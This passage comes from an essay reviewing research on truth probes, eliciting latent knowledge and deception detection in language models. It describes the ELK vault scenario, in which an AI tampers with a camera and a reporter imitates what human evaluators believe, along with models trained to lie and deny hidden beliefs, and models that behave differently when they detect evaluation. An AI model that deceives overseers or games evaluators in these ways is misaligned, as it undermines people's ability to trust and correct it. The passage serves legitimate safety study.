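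Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach LLaMA to decline questions like the ones it had got wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined only 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. The training had taught it to decline when recall was weak, so it would not help with a question about Obama's birthplace.

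### Typos, odd word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the separation between true and false statements survives superficial changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered sentences into forms such as "Much to learn, you still have", and translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how unusual the result was, they used perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens of a text:

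$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(u_i \mid u_1,\ldots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Here u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the statement. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC started at 0.96 or more on simple statements and fell as perplexity rose. It also fell for the other models and datasets, though by widely varying amounts.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline didn't come only from applying an old probe to new text. They infer that the models' knowledge is tied to familiar wording. That is plausible, but a typo can also destroy information. If "Niger" loses its last letter or gains one, the hidden state may no longer identify the country, and a person might misread the sentence too. Machine translation can also turn a true statement into a false one.

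The result also does not show that probes fail under rewording in general, because Haller and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Cho and colleagues did test them, and their probe still scored 0.926. Negation did not hurt performance either once Haller and colleagues retrained the probe. This suggests that Azaria and Mitchell's method failed on negated statements because of how the probe had been fitted, not because the hidden states lacked the information.

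On unfamiliar text, P(True) on Llama 3.1 8B declined faster than the probes did, so such text doesn't give outputs an advantage. An evaluator who expects misspelled or translated questions needs to test either method on them.

### A third category

A probe with only two labels must assign one of them to every sentence, including sentences about which the model has learned nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that a common two-way probe gave high scores to a sentence about places that don't exist. They instead trained a probe to label statements as true, false or neither. Their "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

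Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method trains one classifier for each label and combines their scores into three probabilities. It also learns which tokens are most informative instead of always using the last one, and it uses conformal prediction to abstain when the evidence is weak. Across 16 open models, they found a third signal distinct from those for true and false, and the signals for true and false weren't always opposites.

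A third label suits the question about Brenda Johnston, where the model has no information that favours one city. The probe might not apply that label to her case, though. An invented word such as "Staakess" is unusual, so the probe could be detecting strange names rather than missing facts. Questions about obscure but real people with ordinary names would be a better test.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that people assign the labels from their own knowledge. The statement that Bissau is in Congo is false, but nobody knows in advance whether a given model classifies it as false. They try to allow for this by dropping training examples with a weak signal. Their method is meant to identify what the model treats as true, which isn't the same as detecting errors.

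In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with five documents and trained a probe to classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting before the model answered. The probe's accuracy reached 0.91 for the best models, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Most attempts to get the same classification by prompting stayed near chance, but on gpt-oss-20b, the only model tested that writes out its reasoning, the best prompt matched the probe's accuracy of 0.82.

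The conflicting documents may have been too easy to spot. Huq and colleagues made each conflict by copying a document and changing the answer in the copy. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting two nearly identical passages, whereas real sources that disagree rarely share their wording.

### Reading a different model

Rathmayr and colleagues applied a probe to the hidden states of a model that hadn't written the answer being checked. They gave this model, which they call the observer, some documents, a question and another model's finished answer. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the answer and estimates whether the answer is ungrounded, meaning that it contains something the documents don't support. If a probe works because it detects how a model arrived at its answer, it should need the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

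Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on human annotations of answers from six models, including GPT-4, and tested them on 2,700 further answers. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers. A classifier trained to mark unsupported passages in the text reached 0.864, and averaging its scores with those of the best probe gave 0.924. When they left one of the six models out of training, performance on that model's answers fell by about 0.02 at most.

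The experiment included no probe trained on the hidden states of the models that wrote the answers, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by reading a different model's hidden states. It shows that an observer can detect ungrounded answers well, but not that it can detect false ones, because an answer can be true without support in the documents.

An observer's hidden states reflect the text, the documents and the observer's own training, but not how the other model produced its answer. This method therefore counts against the third premise, at least for this kind of error, as do the correctness models that judge another system's answers.

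The observer's own outputs were much less useful than its hidden states. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether any part of the answer lacked support, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728. They used one untuned prompt, and the lowest figure is below chance, so better prompts or a different cut-off might narrow the gap. The probe also learned from 15,090 labelled answers, whereas the prompt contained none.

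### What labels add to hidden states

The rule based on two averages makes it easy to see what a labelled probe measures. Its direction is

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

where the two terms are the average hidden states of the statements that people labelled true and false. This is a statistical description of a labelled sample. If every true statement in the sample were about cities and every false one about animals, the same formula would produce a probe for cities. A trained linear probe chooses its weights differently, but it too summarises how hidden states went together with labels.

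A probe is therefore a kind of track record that groups past answers by the model's internal activity instead of by topic or stated confidence. Its success supports the view that evaluators lack labelled errors more than the view that they need an account of representation.

Hidden states let an evaluator group answers more finely than outputs do. This helps when the model has computed something relevant that is lost in its outputs, as on the short maze paths, and when the evaluator has labels for similar questions. Researchers can attribute the improvement to internal access only if the probe beats both the model's token probabilities with a fitted cut-off and a classifier trained on the visible text. Preferably, it should also beat an observer with the same labels. The studies used open models that are small by current standards, and few made all these comparisons.

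Knowing what a probe detects is more useful when the questions differ from those it was tested on. A probe that succeeds on TruthfulQA might detect truth, a claim's reputation as a myth, or familiarity. All three would explain its success, but they predict different failures. A probe that detects reputation should accept a new falsehood that nobody has debunked, and one that detects familiarity should reject an obscure truth. An evaluator who could establish which property the probe detects would know which answers to check first, before collecting labels for them.

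## Telling a mistake from a lie

One repeated error described earlier was a model's claim that aluminium is the lightest widely used structural metal, when magnesium is lighter. Four models could write that same false sentence for different reasons. The first has learned little about metals and names a familiar one. The second has picked up the misconception from articles that contain it. The third is playing a careless pupil in a sketch the user asked for. The fourth represents magnesium as the lightest, by whatever conditions for representation one accepts, but names aluminium because its training rewarded it for promoting a company's aluminium products.

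Nobody could tell from the sentence alone which model wrote it. The cases differ in what else a user should distrust and in what the model is likely to answer next:

| Why the model wrote it | Reason for distrust | Likely later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model lacks information about metals | Other metals when the user asks again |
| Misconception | The model learned from text that repeats popular errors | Aluminium in every wording, and a claim that magnesium is denser |
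| Requested role | The line belongs to a character | Magnesium once the sketch is over |
| Lie | The model gives false answers where they serve an aim | Magnesium in a physics exercise, aluminium to a customer |

These predictions are rough. A model that lacks the answer may repeat a default guess, and a model that lies in every setting gives the same answers as one with the misconception.

An engineer choosing a metal doesn't need to know whether a model's claim that magnesium is denser than aluminium is a mistake or a lie. The densities, about 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre for magnesium and about 2.7 for aluminium, are enough to reject it. The cause matters to someone who wants to predict or prevent other errors, because missing data, a misconception, a role the model is playing and a reward for false answers call for different remedies.

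Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the difference between accuracy and honesty in exact terms. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the system's own best guess. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o)$$

where P_A is the probability according to the system's own model of the world and o is what it has observed. For the model with the misconception, "aluminium" is honest but untruthful, and "magnesium" would be truthful but dishonest. A perfect error detector would flag "aluminium", and a perfect detector of dishonesty would flag "magnesium". The pupil's line in the sketch isn't honest by this definition either, although it deceives nobody.

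### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to report what it represents, including things that people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduce it with an imaginary vault that an AI system guards:

1. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a proposed series of actions by the vault's machinery. It predicts what the camera will show.
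2. People judge which predicted videos look good, and software searches for actions that lead to such videos.
3. The search may find actions that tamper with the camera, so that the video shows a diamond after a thief has taken it.
4. To catch this, developers add a reporter, a further part of the network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer.

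Christiano and colleagues reason that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict the false picture. That is plausible but not certain, because the transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly did not seem to have learned the forces behind them.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal states into an answer in human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

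| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters agree on every case that people can label, so they get the same training score. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

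Even the direct translator would not be a perfect guard. If the thief's trick also fooled the predictor, an honest report would be wrong.

### Why more labels don't settle it

More footage of quiet nights and visible thefts would leave the two reporters tied. New labels can separate them only if the labeller knows something that a person watching the video would miss. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get such labels:

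1. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the result. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer now makes mistakes, but one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could invent does not. It would still fail if the AI system exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.
2. AI assistants teach people more science before they label. This extends what people can label, but training a network to predict well may take less computing than bringing people to the same understanding. The predictor could therefore stay ahead.
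3. People adopt the best predictive model that a computer search can find. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and people could then not use it to answer the question.

Each method rules out simulators of less informed people and leaves a simulator of the best-informed labeller.

Friedl and colleagues turned this reasoning into theorems. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and a system can learn to predict them, then every optimal system simulates the evaluator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward.

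The "may" in the theorem about perfect evaluators makes it fairly weak, since many rules fit any finite set of labels. But the rival rule here, imitating human judgment, is a real pattern, because human judgment produced the labels. The vault is a difficult case for the view that an evaluator lacks only labelled errors, because nobody can label the errors that matter most there.

### Replies

One proposal is to penalise complexity during training, which might favour the direct translator even if the labels can't. A human simulator has to model how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. Christiano and colleagues reply that if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, the dictionary could be longer than the model of human reasoning.

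In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One prize-winning proposal used the example of a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter in successive versions. Once the screen rises between two frames, the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", although the event has hardly changed. Developers could penalise such jumps. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its view of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" would barely change what it stores but would greatly change the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

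Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels to give a statement and its negation probabilities that are far apart and add up to about 1. They reported accuracy often above 80%. When *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* tried the method on simple factual statements with LLaMA 30B, accuracy was 50% to 57%, about the same as guessing. Even a successful probe might be detecting popular opinion rather than truth, since popular opinion can also be coherent.

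*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it at deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The training doesn't include an ideal evaluator, so this method also relies on the model to generalise in the intended way.

The counterexamples describe what could happen, not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, but a developer might accept one that usually works. Measuring how often a method works requires labels for the hard cases, so researchers would have to build test problems whose answers they know but the labellers don't.

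### Labelling an example of deception

A similar difficulty arises in measuring how well a deception detector works, which requires examples known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Calling an example deceptive therefore requires a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to do. The paper describes three ways such claims go wrong.

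A learned reflex can look like deliberate deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be fooling its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, a reflex is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

A model that gives a false answer may be playing a part. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but it described its own posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK would mark the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to receive a given prompt in real use, and most rated the MASK prompts much less plausible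 than prompts from real users.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They did not have this difficulty when they told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen. If Gemini believed the first prompt, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake and not a lie.

These problems affect current labels for lies. In one experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This assumes that the model's belief is the same under both prompts, and it may count playing a requested role as lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent, so it still requires knowing what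 the model believes.

Like Dennett, Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Attributing beliefs is easier with animals, whose aims we can usually guess. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, we can infer that it expects food there. With language models, both the aims and the beliefs are uncertain, and in a plain conversation the only behaviour we can observe is more text.

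### Models trained to lie

Training a model to lie may not produce clear examples of lying. A model trained to call the sky green may come to believe it, or may repeat the words without any sense that they are false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

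They then trained 13 models that reveal their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. One acts on the belief that the user is a woman. When the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it uses the feminine form and cites the user's gender as the reason in its reasoning. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does and should deny it, then denies it.

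Cooney and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. On ordinary models prompted to lie, three detectors that use hidden states or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, these scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read those models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

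That bias is hard to avoid. Showing that a model's output contradicts its beliefs is a form of lie detection, so researchers can confirm only lies that some method already detects. The low scores are still informative, because these detectors missed lies that were plain in the reasoning. But a high score would not show that a detector also catches lies that aren't evident in the reasoning.

### Pritchard's two conditions

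In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) thinks that generative AI systems can't lie, but that we shouldn't trust them as sources of information. He separates trust in people from trust in objects. Both involve relying on something for an outcome, but a person can betray our trust, while a car that won't start only disappoints us.

He thinks we should trust a person as an informant only if they present what they believe to be true. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. He says her pupils should rely on her lessons but would feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. In his view, generative AI fails this condition because it only imitates human thought and doesn't understand its own words, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve them. Like the argument that language models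 produce bullshit, this one moves quickly from what training rewards to conclusions about what happens inside the network.

Pritchard's condition for trusting anything, including an object, is safety. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. Suppose a parachute opens on 99% of jumps but, because of a design flaw, comes close to failing every time. It is reliable but not safe, so a skydiver shouldn't trust it. Pritchard argues that generative AI is similar because it is usually right, but its hallucinations reveal an indifference to truth, so any answer could easily have been false. He also holds that knowledge requires safety, so in his view nobody can gain knowledge by accepting an answer merely because an AI system gave it. Someone who checks the answer can still gain knowledge from it.

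Pritchard cites as evidence of indifference that chatbots usually withdraw a false claim when a user challenges it, whereas a liar would insist and a confused person would not concede so readily. But a model that tends to agree with its users would withdraw a true claim too, so a retraction is little evidence of why the model made the claim. It also doesn't follow that every answer is unsafe. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital under every wording could not easily have answered otherwise. Believing the model about capital cities may be a safe policy even if believing everything it says is not, which is the generality problem again.

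### Dependable tools

The opposing view is that users of a tool need only dependable performance. People rely on a thermometer without asking whether it believes its reading. Pritchard concedes much of this when he says that trust in objects is largely reliance and that the pupils should rely on their teacher. He adds safety, but a defender of the tool view can question whether safety is worth having apart from performance.

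Suppose two parachutes each open on 99% of jumps, but one of them comes close to failing every time. If the next jump is like the earlier ones, the risk is 1% with either. The flawed parachute is worse only if conditions may change, because a strong wind could turn its near-failures into failures. In that case, safety means working dependably in a wider range of conditions, and engineers can test for that in the wind.

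Pritchard's lottery example is an objection to this reply. Given the long odds, a ticket has almost certainly lost, yet he says that only someone who has seen the result, for instance in a good newspaper, knows that it has. He adds that we'd be appalled if someone tore up our ticket because of the odds. But keeping a ticket has no downside and might bring a fortune, which explains the reaction without appealing to knowledge. Someone who only wants right answers has little reason to prefer the newspaper if judging by the odds leads to fewer errors.

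Lies are a harder problem for the tool view than mistakes are, because a model that lies only when it expects nobody to check could have a perfect track record. Cooney and colleagues make the related point that a single harmful action might be a mistake that won't recur, while evidence that the model also had a harmful aim is a stronger reason to expect more harmful actions.

A defender of the tool view can answer that this is still a matter of performance. Smith and colleagues mention a purely behavioural test that varies how obvious it is that the model is under evaluation and checks whether its behaviour changes. Cooney and colleagues accept that a detector of general misbehaviour could be useful in an audit even if it doesn't detect lying specifically, since the aim is to prevent harm whatever the model believes. But the behavioural test works only if the model can't tell a staged absence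 of supervision from a real one.
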